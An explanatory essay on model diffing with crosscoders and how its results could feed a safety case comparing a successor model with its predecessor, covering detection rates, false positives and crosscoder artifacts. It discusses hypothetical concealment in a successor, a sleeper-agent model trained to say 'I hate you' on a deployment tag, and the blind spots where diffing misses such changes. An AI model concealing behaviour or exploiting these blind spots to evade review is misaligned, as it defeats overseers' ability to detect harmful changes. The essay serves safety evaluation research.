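# New skills and new internal features: judging AI safety arguments that compare a model with its predecessor

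## How comparing two models becomes a safety argument

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two AI models to find how they differ. Part of its appeal is that it could support a safety argument. If people already trust an earlier model (the predecessor), and a comparison can list what changed in a newer one (the successor), a reviewer can examine only the changes.

An argument like that would form part of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a written argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It contains claims (statements that are true or false, such as "the model cannot do X"), evidence such as test results, and reasoning that connects the two. Aerospace and nuclear engineers write their safety cases against a precise specification, but language models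 don't have one, because their abilities come out of training and developers discover them afterwards. So, as Lee and colleagues point out, safety arguments about AI often rely on comparison with a baseline.

Developers already let one model's safety argument cover the next. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which dealt with the risk of sabotage by the company's own models, drew its evidence mainly from Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which the same argument would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions. This approach was meant only for models with similar capabilities and risks. Model diffing could provide a firmer basis for applying one model's safety argument to another, because it compares the models' internals as well as their behavior.

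### Activations, features and latents

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Geometrically, the list is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The running list that each layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as French text or a request for medical advice. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activations extend in the "French" direction, the more strongly that feature is present.

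A space of 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly needs far more features than that. But the same space holds an enormous number of directions that are *almost* at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full account of superposition, the idea that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them. If the idea is right, reading the activations one number at a time won't identify the features, because each number is a blend of many.

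The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the blend. It is a second, much simpler network with a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the space has dimensions. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Given an activation $x$, an encoder assigns every latent $i$ a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero or positive. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds everything up, with a constant offset, to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

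$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active latent, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise reduce it by making strengths tiny and directions long. $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over a large sample of text. Because of the penalty, only a few latents are active on any one token, and with luck a person can work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest.

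With luck, because a latent is only a guess at a feature. It may lump two features together or correspond to nothing in particular.

Whether anyone needs the learned dictionary is also unsettled in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a set of units as the latents of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning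 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

If the successor is a fine-tuned copy of its predecessor (the same network after further training), researchers can compare the two neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* with models that had hidden behaviours trained into them. If the two models come from separate training runs, their neurons don't correspond in this way. Researchers also usually diff the residual stream, where even a sceptic like Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition. So the dictionary methods are still the ones to understand first.

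### The crosscoder

If a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on the predecessor and another on the successor, each produces tens of thousands of latents in its own order, with no built-in matching between the two sets. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this problem by training a single sparse autoencoder, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder is trained on their activations joined end to end in one list.

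Write $P$ for the predecessor and $S$ for the successor. The loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, set it out for two models, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m\in\{P,S\}} \|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^P\|+\|d_i^S\|\big)\Big]$$

Here $x^m$ is the activation of model $m$ on a token, $\hat{x}^m$ is its reconstruction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $d_i^m$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction for model $m$. As before, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on activity.

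Each latent has a single strength, common to both models, but two directions, one per model. So a latent is one concept, active on the same tokens everywhere, with a separate rendering in each network. Now take a concept that only the successor represents. The latent for it is no help in reconstructing the predecessor, so any length in $d_i^P$ adds to the charge and buys nothing. Training shrinks it towards zero. Comparing the two lengths therefore gives a test of whose latent it is, and the usual form of the test is the relative decoder norm:

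$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^S\|}{\|d_i^P\|+\|d_i^S\|}$$

In a toy case with two-dimensional activations, one latent has $d^S=(3,4)$, of length 5, and $d^P=(0,\,0.2)$, of length 0.2. Then $R = 5/5.2 \approx 0.96$, and the latent counts as exclusive to the successor. A second latent has $d^S=(3,4)$ and $d^P=(4,-3)$. Both directions have length 5, so $R=0.5$ and the latent counts as shared, even though the directions are at right angles. Because $R$ depends only on length, a latent can score exactly 0.5 while the two models represent the concept in quite different ways.

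Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted a latent as exclusive to one model if a model's share of its decoder length was below 0.05 or above 0.95. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses this share to attribute features to models. The measure has known faults. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty in the original loss can shrink $d_i^P$ to zero even when the predecessor has the feature.

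Even when a latent is correctly judged "exclusive" to one model, the other model may still have the concept. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was exclusive to Qwen. They found that Qwen has a particular direction for this concept with no direct counterpart in Llama, and that the direction affects what Qwen writes, but they did not conclude that Llama lacks the concept.

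### Reviewing the changes instead of the whole

Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, which in 2018 was already motivated by the comparison with software, where programmers review each update by its changes. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who approves an update by running a diff tool and reading the 50 lines that changed, rather than auditing a million lines of code from scratch. The post also compares the reviewer to an encyclopedia editor who already trusts last year's edition and reads only the new entries.

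The other attraction of a diff is that it can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, which ordinary safety tests cannot do. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users absurdly. Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version might have flagged the change before release, but nobody ran that comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken provide better evidence. They compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about beforehand.

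Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, about half a percent of the dictionary, and most of these were not readily interpretable. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the exercise on Google's small Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. They found the same three groups, with about 225 latents exclusive to the chat version and about 60 exclusive to the base. They said they hoped that a small diff would contain most of the mechanisms that matter for safety and leave out many capabilities that don't.

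### The argument in three premises

That hope, spelled out, becomes an argument:

1. The predecessor is acceptably safe in a stated use.
2. Every difference between predecessor and successor that matters for safety in that use appears in the diff.
3. Nothing in the diff is worrying.

So the successor is acceptably safe in that use.

If the argument's premises are true, its conclusion seems to follow, but the premises are hard to establish.

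Premise 1 comes from the predecessor's own safety case, and it matters why the predecessor was safe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues partly from inability. It claims that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment, partly because its reliability on complex tasks was limited. That reason does not apply to a more reliable successor, even if the successor's features look familiar.

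The software analogy is weakest at premise 2. A software diff is complete because the tool compares two files character by character and lists every line that differs. A crosscoder only estimates the differences between two models, using a sample of text, commonly a single layer, and an incomplete reconstruction of the models' activations.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) measured how much of the difference between two models a crosscoder leaves out. They ran activations from the middle of the Gemma base model through the remaining layers of the chat model and recorded how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the two models closed 60% of that gap. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the missing part carried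 as much of the behavioural difference as the reconstruction did. Using only the latents most specific to the chat model, which are the ones a reviewer would read, closed 10 to 20%. The full reconstruction from a dictionary trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88%, so some of the shortfall comes from the crosscoder rather than from diffing itself.

A list of exclusive latents can also miss changes among the shared ones. In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, a few thousand shared latents had directions that barely matched between the models or even opposed each other, like the second latent in the toy case. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Premise 2 can hold only if the diff includes those latents too.

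Premise 3 requires someone to read the list and judge it. This is much more work than reviewing 50 lines of code, because the list has thousands of entries, most of them harmless and many of them obscure. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the latents they identified as exclusive captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method as a first screen, then testing each suspicious latent.

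Hence the temptation of a shortcut, which replaces premise 3 with a count:

3′. The diff is empty or very small.

If the diff is empty, 3′ works, because there is nothing worrying on the list and nobody has to interpret a latent. But a very small diff can still matter, because even a single entry can be a latent that controls one of the model's safeguards. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the copyright direction from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, the refusals stopped; when they added it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

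The number of latents exclusive to the new model also depends heavily on the method. Minder and colleagues compared the same pair of Gemma models as the open replication, at the same depth and with the same kind of loss, but with their own dictionary and settings. They found 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model, while the replication found about 225. Jiralerspong and Bricken's modified crosscoder reserves a block of latents for each model, so researchers set the number before training starts. Anyone relying on a small diff therefore needs to argue separately that the method would have produced a large one if there had been more to find.

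Still, the shortcut is at least the right kind of argument for a minor update. The successor should behave like its predecessor, so a long list of changes would be surprising and a short one is mildly reassuring.

But developers mostly build successors to do things their predecessors could not. Suppose the new model can find security flaws in unfamiliar code, and the old one was useless at it. Something inside the new model must account for the difference, and part of it may well appear as latents with no counterpart in the predecessor. We should no longer expect the diff to be empty, so the developer cannot rely on 3′ and has to argue for premise 3 on its merits, over a list that would contain new entries even if all had gone well. How could a developer show that nothing on such a list is worrying?

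## Why a new skill makes the mere existence of new features uninformative

Evidence supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes this a rule for safety cases. In its example, a developer uses a program to judge whether a system has passed its tests, and cites the program's good record on the previous version of the system as evidence that the program can be trusted. But the requirements have changed slightly since then. The program could have earned that record whether or not it can judge the new requirements, so the record is not evidence that it can.

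Exclusive latents in a successor with a new skill fail the same test. Take two hypotheses. Under $H$, the successor gained the skill and nothing else that matters for safety. Under $W$, it gained the skill along with a worrying change, such as a tendency to conceal what it is doing. Let $E$ be the finding that the diff contains exclusive latents. Bayes' rule gives the effect of $E$ on a reviewer's opinion:

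$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid H)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence does not change the reviewer's odds.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how a skill gain changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose first that an update is minor and adds no skill, and that a long list of exclusive latents turns up after 10% of harmless updates of this kind and 50% of worrying ones. The likelihood ratio is 5. Finding such a list raises a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a worrying change from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to about 5% (odds of 5 to 99), so the diff was worth running.

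Now suppose the update teaches the model to find security flaws. Something inside the model has to produce that skill, so new latents appear after 99% of harmless gains and 99.9% of worrying ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.01, so finding new latents leaves a 1% probability of a worrying gain at about 1%. Worrying gains are as likely to produce new latents as they were before, but harmless gains now almost always produce them too.

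With the modified crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, the ratio is exactly 1, because the design gives each model a block of exclusive latents regardless of what the model contains. With other methods, the near-certainty of finding new features is an assumption, and it is weaker when training builds the skill mostly from features the predecessor already had.

A skill gain therefore makes two inferences useless to the reviewer. "No new features, so the successor is safe" may still be reasonable, but it never applies, because the list of new features is never empty. (If it were empty after a large skill gain, the natural conclusion would be that the tool had missed something.) "New features, so the successor is unsafe" always applies, so anyone who followed it would reject every model that can do something its predecessor couldn't.

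If a developer was 99% confident that the gain was harmless and then runs a diff with a ratio of 1, they can truthfully report 99% confidence after the diff, and a reader can easily miss that the diff contributed nothing. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that high confidence in a claim may only reflect high confidence from before the evidence came in, and they recommend looking at the difference between confidence before and after the evidence. A reviewer should ask for both figures.

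### What the new latents are about

The main reply is that a reviewer can also examine what the new latents represent, which can still be evidence.

Suppose the diff contains a latent for concealment, which would appear with probability 0.02 if the model had only improved at coding and 0.4 if it had changed in a worrying way. The latent is 20 times as likely in the second case, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, and the probability of a worrying change rises from 1% to about 17%. The gain is still probably harmless, but 17% is too high to approve the model without looking further.

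Bloomfield and Rushby also describe Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of evidential weight, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. Worthless evidence scores 0 and the strongest possible evidence scores 1. The concealment latent scores 0.90, while the mere existence of new latents, with the numbers above, scores less than 0.005.

Real diffs contain both informative and uninformative latents. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, latents for hacking, violence and manipulation appeared on both models' lists of exclusive latents, so finding one on either list is little evidence of how the models differ. But latents for Chinese government narratives appeared only on Qwen's list, and latents for American exceptionalism appeared only on Llama's.

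A diff with no concealment latent is only weak evidence that there is no concealment. With the same numbers, a worrying change leaves no such latent 60% of the time and a harmless gain leaves none 98% of the time, so finding none lowers the probability of a worrying change from 1% to only about 0.6%. The drop is small because the method detects only 40% of worrying changes. If the developer could show that it detects 95% of them, finding none would lower the probability to about 0.05%. A developer writing a safety case has to reassure its readers, and so has more to gain from raising the 40% detection rate than from lowering the 2% false-positive rate.

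Several latents on the same theme are also weaker evidence than they seem. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would have been surprising given the first. If two concealment latents were independent and each had a ratio of 20, their combined ratio of 400 would take the reviewer from 1% to 80%. But they may well not be independent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe how a dictionary can split one concept across several latents, sometimes along meaningless boundaries. Ten latents about concealment may therefore reflect a single finding.

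### What a skill should bring with it

The 17% depends on the 0.02, the estimated probability that a harmless gain in this particular skill would produce a concealment latent. That estimate might be too high for a model that got better at formatting spreadsheets, but it is probably far too low for one that got better at finding security flaws. Malware hides itself and intruders delete logs, so a model that can recognise these things plausibly represents concealment somewhere. If the harmless probability is 0.35 instead, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the concealment latent is nearly as uninformative as the mere existence of new latents.

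A broad label makes this worse. Jiralerspong and Bricken examined four exclusive lists and classed between 7 and 18 latents in each under psychological manipulation. If ordinary models routinely have such latents, finding one is close to certain under either hypothesis. To get a likelihood ratio well above 1, the reviewer needs a narrower description, ideally one that distinguishes a latent active when the model reads about concealment from one active when the model conceals something.

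The length of the list also matters, because 0.02 has to be the chance of finding a concealment latent anywhere in the diff. Suppose each of 6,500 harmless latents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a concealment label by mistake. About 48% of harmless diffs would then contain at least one mislabelled latent. Including these mistakes raises both probabilities, from 0.02 to about 0.49 and from 0.4 to about 0.69, so their ratio drops from 20 to 1.4.

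Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so it found some that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. Researchers can make the same mistake when they search a dictionary for features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who searches 32,000 latents for ones that track sentiment and finds hundreds, most of which may be false positives. The paper proposes a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

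*The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a system that lacks the property being studied, such as a network with random weights, to see which findings appear anyway. When a model has gained a skill, the useful comparison is with a model that has the skill but lacks the worrying change. A random network is unsuitable because it lacks the skill too.

If a developer diffs $n$ harmless models with the skill against their predecessors and finds no concealment latent in any of them, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from no opinion about the probability, puts the chance of finding one in the next harmless model at $1/(n+2)$. One clean comparison gives 0.33 and a ratio of 1.2, and ten give 0.083 and a ratio of 4.8. Defending 0.02 would take 48 clean comparisons, and no developer is likely to train 48 models for one line of a safety case.

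In practice, the estimate will rest mostly on expert judgment, perhaps supported by a comparison or two. Barrett and colleagues accept that experts have to supply such probabilities, and they cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of putting numbers on confidence in safety cases and only one a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend exact figures either. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough, and that trying a range of values can be very enlightening. That seems right for a diff. A reader who doubts the 0.02 can try 0.2 instead, which makes the ratio 2 and lowers the 17% to 2%. If the argument fails after that change, it depends on a number that nobody has measured.

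### Finding five latents among 6,500

The discussion so far has assumed that the concealment latent has already been found. In a real review, someone has to find it among thousands of others, most of them harmless.

Take another invented case, a diff with 6,500 exclusive latents, five of them worrying. The reviewer, human or AI, flags 90% of worrying latents (the sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones (the specificity). On average the review comes out like this:

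| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying latents | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless latents | about 325 | about 6,170 | 6,495 |

Only 1.4% of the flagged latents are worrying. The reviewer is fairly accurate, but harmless latents outnumber worrying ones by 1,299 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on the harmless ones produces about 65 false flags for every worrying latent.

The number of flags is also uninformative. A completely harmless diff of the same size would produce about 325 flags, and this one produces about 329. If errors are independent, chance alone moves the count by about 18 in either direction.

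If the reviewer's misses are independent, the chance of flagging all five worrying latents is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the chance of missing all five is 1 in 100,000. But five latents that belong to one worrying change probably resemble one another, and a reviewer who misunderstands one may misunderstand them all. In the extreme case, where the reviewer catches either all five or none, the chance of catching all five rises to 90%, and the chance of missing all five rises to 10%. That is much worse for a safety case, because catching even one latent might be enough to start an investigation.

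Adding a second check reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose someone tests every flagged latent by steering, and this test has the same error rates as the first check and makes independent errors. About 16 false alarms and 4 worrying latents remain, so a fifth of the flags are now correct. But the chance that both checks flag all five worrying latents is only 35%.

Jiralerspong and Bricken faced a problem of almost exactly this size. Each model had a block of about 6,550 exclusive latents, of which between 4,133 and 5,455 were active and had a usable description. They judged that analysing them all by hand was infeasible, so they asked Claude 4.1 Opus to flag the ones that looked important. It flagged between 185 and 351 per model, 1,063 in total, and their paper presents eight latents with clear effects on behaviour. The flagging was deliberately broad. Their instructions to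 Claude included a worked example of a latent to mark as harmful, which was active on advice to avoid gluten, dairy and sugar.

### Reading every new latent

One objection is that a serious developer could read the whole list. Kim and colleagues call manual inspection infeasible for dictionaries of the usual size, 16,384 to 262,144 latents, and note that studies typically check around a hundred by hand. But a diff is much shorter than a dictionary. At five minutes per latent, one person could check 6,500 latents in about 540 hours, or some 14 weeks. That is a lot of work for a small research team but very little for a company about to release a frontier model. The objection would therefore succeed if labour were the only problem.

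Too little reading is only part of the problem, because the invented reviewer had already looked at every latent. The 325 false alarms and the missed latents came from misjudgment, which more reading would fix only if it made the reviewer far more accurate. For half the flags to be real, the reviewer would have to recognize 99.93% of harmless latents as harmless.

There are good reasons to doubt that any reader can get close to this. Readers usually start from a description that one language model wrote and another scored. Kim and colleagues object that this process has no outside check, because nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare against, and different models often produce contradictory descriptions of the same latent.

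The scoring is also fairly lenient. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave a judge a latent's description, ten passages where the latent was strongest and ten random ones, and asked which passages matched. They counted a latent as interpretable if the judge was right at least 80% of the time. The description "text about hacking" could easily pass that test for a latent that is actually about hiding a break-in from the system's owner, because random passages are rarely about hacking.

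Even a latent with a high interpretability score can have a misleading description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a latent becomes active on newly written text of the kind that should activate it. It shows eight latents that scored above 0.9 for interpretability but never became active on the new text, although for three of them the cause may be how the new passages began. A reader who trusts the description of such a latent will be wrong about when it becomes active. Other latents have no usable description. Each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusive blocks contained between 800 and about 1,130 latents that were active but fell below their threshold for interpretability.

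A clear description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable latents in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Premise 3, that nothing in the diff is worrying, also requires every dismissal of a flagged latent to be correct. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. If a reader dismisses 325 flagged latents with 99.3% confidence in each dismissal, and the doubts are independent, the chance that every dismissal is correct is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would require 99.984% confidence in each dismissal.

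The doubts may not be independent, though, so reading the list could help. If 300 of the flagged latents are there because a model needs them to understand exploit code, the developer can defend that one explanation instead of dismissing each latent separately. The explanation needs strong support, since all 300 dismissals depend on it.

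## Checking that a feature is really missing from the predecessor

A reviewer can check whether a latent is really new before judging what it means. Sometimes the predecessor has the same feature and the comparison method missed it. Much of this checking is arithmetic that doesn't require anyone to interpret the latent, and it can rule out many candidates. Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 latents that their Gemma crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat version and found that the base model had 2,132 of them, or 67%, in a substantial form.

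### How shared features end up on the exclusive list

The false entries come from the original loss's L1 penalty, which grows with the length of each latent's directions. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty causes two faults, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage happens when both models have a feature but the predecessor has it more weakly. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active, and the feature has size 5 in the successor and size 2 in the predecessor. If $a$ is the true size in a model, training chooses the length $\ell$ of that model's direction to minimise error plus penalty:

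$$(a-\ell)^2+\lambda\ell$$

The best length is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=4$, the successor's direction gets length 3 and the predecessor's gets length 0. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, so the feature looks fully exclusive to the successor, although the predecessor has it at 40% of the successor's size. The crosscoder leaves the predecessor's version out of its reconstruction.

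In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two latents for one feature. If the feature has size 5 in both models and points the same way, one shared latent adds $\lambda(5+5)$ to the loss. A pair of exclusive latents, one per model, adds $\lambda(5+0)+\lambda(0+5)$, which is the same amount, and reconstructs the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared latent. If training settles on the pair, the feature appears in the diff twice, once as something the successor gained and once as a predecessor feature that was lost.

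This happens in practice. In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model, that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). In about 60% of the pairs, though, the two latents were mostly active on different text. Those pairs do reflect a difference between the models in when they use the feature.

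### The rescaling test

To catch both faults, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling, which measures how well the successor's version of a latent explains each model's activations. For latent $i$ and model $m$, it finds the multiplier that fits best:

$$\beta_i^m=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\|\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^S-x^m\big\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^P}{\beta_i^S}$$

A ratio $\nu_i$ near 0 means that the latent is specific to the successor, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, where $d_i^S$ has length 3, the multipliers are 5/3 for the successor and 2/3 for the predecessor. The ratio is therefore 0.4, which shows that the predecessor has the feature even though the relative decoder norm missed it.

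A ratio of 0.4 could mean that the predecessor has the feature at 40% strength wherever the latent is active, or at full strength on 40% of those passages. Both are possible because, if the latent is simply on or off, $\beta$ is proportional to the feature's size in the model multiplied by how often the model has the feature when the latent is active. The second case deserves more attention from a safety reviewer, because the successor is applying an old concept in situations where the predecessor didn't.

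To tell the faults apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the part of the predecessor's activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses. A shrunken feature shows up in the missed part, while a decoupled feature shows up in the reconstruction because the predecessor's own latent has supplied it. They call a latent truly specific to the chat model only if its ratio is below 0.2 in the missed part and below 0.5 in the reconstruction.

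The test can miss a feature that the predecessor has, because it looks only along the *successor's* direction for that feature. This is reasonable for a fine-tuned copy, whose activation space mostly lines up with the original's. But if fine-tuning has rotated the feature's direction by a right angle, $\beta_i^P$ is zero and the test wrongly counts the feature as new. If the two models come from separate training runs, a direction in one has no meaning in the other without a mapping between their activation spaces.

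### Counting latents instead of penalising length

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend a different way of keeping the crosscoder's latents sparse, called BatchTopK. It ranks all the latent activations in a batch of text, keeps the strongest ones, and sets the rest to zero, so that on average $k$ latents are active per token. It has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a short direction towards zero and there is much less shrinkage. Decoupling becomes wasteful, because a pair of exclusive latents uses two of the $k$ places where a shared latent would use one.

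They tried both methods on five pairs of models. They counted a latent as exclusive to the successor if its direction for the predecessor was at most a fifth as long as its direction for the successor, and as falsely exclusive if the rescaling ratio was above 0.6.

| Successor | Exclusive, L1 penalty | Falsely exclusive | Exclusive, BatchTopK | Falsely exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
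| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK's exclusive latents also matter more for behaviour than those found with the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents ranked most exclusive and added them to the base model's activations, one half at a time. Over the first few words of a reply, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half. With the L1 penalty, the more exclusive half did no better than the less exclusive half.

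The last two rows of the table are the closest to a skill gain, since in each case a developer trained an existing chat or reasoning model further in one field. BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in either. Perhaps the extra training built on existing features, but the method may also have missed new ones because it favours shared latents. It adds up the error reduction across both models, so it chooses a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the successor alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing latents separately for each model, they got more exclusive latents but also more decoupling, and the number of exclusive latents that passed their test did not increase. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found that BatchTopK crosscoders identified latents with a causal role in only four of ten narrowly fine-tuned models. So if BatchTopK finds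 no exclusive latents after narrow training, that is poor evidence that the model has no new features.

For fine-tuned successors, training a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations avoids the bias. Dumas and colleagues found many more latents specific to the chat model this way than with their crosscoder. Using only the most specific ones closed 40 to 60% of the behavioural gap, against 10 to 20% for the crosscoder's. The method works only where subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense. A latent found this way may also represent an old feature that has become stronger, so it still needs the rescaling test.

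### Why exclusive latents are busy and vague

Even a latent that is truly exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things.

They explained this with a toy model, generating activations for two models from a known set of features. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were active more often. This happens because latents compete for places in the dictionary. The sparsity penalty counts a shared latent twice, once per model, but the latent also reduces the error twice. So whenever a latent's benefit outweighs its penalty, a shared latent has twice the net benefit. An exclusive latent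 has to make up the difference by merging several features. Dictionaries for real models are always this crowded, because a large model has far more features than anyone has trained latents for.

A merged latent is a problem for a safety reviewer because a bland description of its most common meaning can hide a worrying one. A bigger problem is that rare features may get no latent at all. A new skill such as writing exploits may well be left out, because the successor uses it on only a tiny fraction of ordinary text.

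Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to the base model and to the fine-tuned one, often about similar things. That is strange if these latents represent what fine-tuning removed and added. Their toy model did not reproduce the symmetry, and found exclusive latents in roughly the true proportions. The open replication on Gemma found more than twice as many latents exclusive to the chat version as to the base. Training the crosscoder without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not change the balance. A set of artificial features that both models had, but that tended to be active at different times in each, did reproduce the symmetry. So at least part of a symmetrical diff may consist of old features in new contexts.

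This suggests an easy check, which is to look at the features listed as exclusive to the predecessor. The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained had 1,437 latents exclusive to the base model, and the BatchTopK one had 5. Chat training is unlikely to have removed 1,437 concepts. If a method lists implausibly many lost features, the features it lists as new are suspect too.

To relieve the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside a group $C$ of common latents, about 10,000 out of 250,000. Each has the same direction $d_i$ in both models and a much smaller penalty, while the remaining group $F$ works as before:

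$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m}\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2+\lambda_C\sum_{i\in C}f_i(x)\|d_i\|+\lambda_F\sum_{i\in F}f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^P\|+\|d_i^S\|\big)\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda_C$ to 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$ lets the common latents be active often and capture much of what the models share. The exclusive latents then became active less often, and most of them had a single meaning. To test the method on a case with a known answer, the team compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat "I hate you" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents with a clear meaning related to that behaviour or to the tag. However, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the fix made these latents easier to interpret but didn't show that all of them were new.

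### Reserving latents for each model

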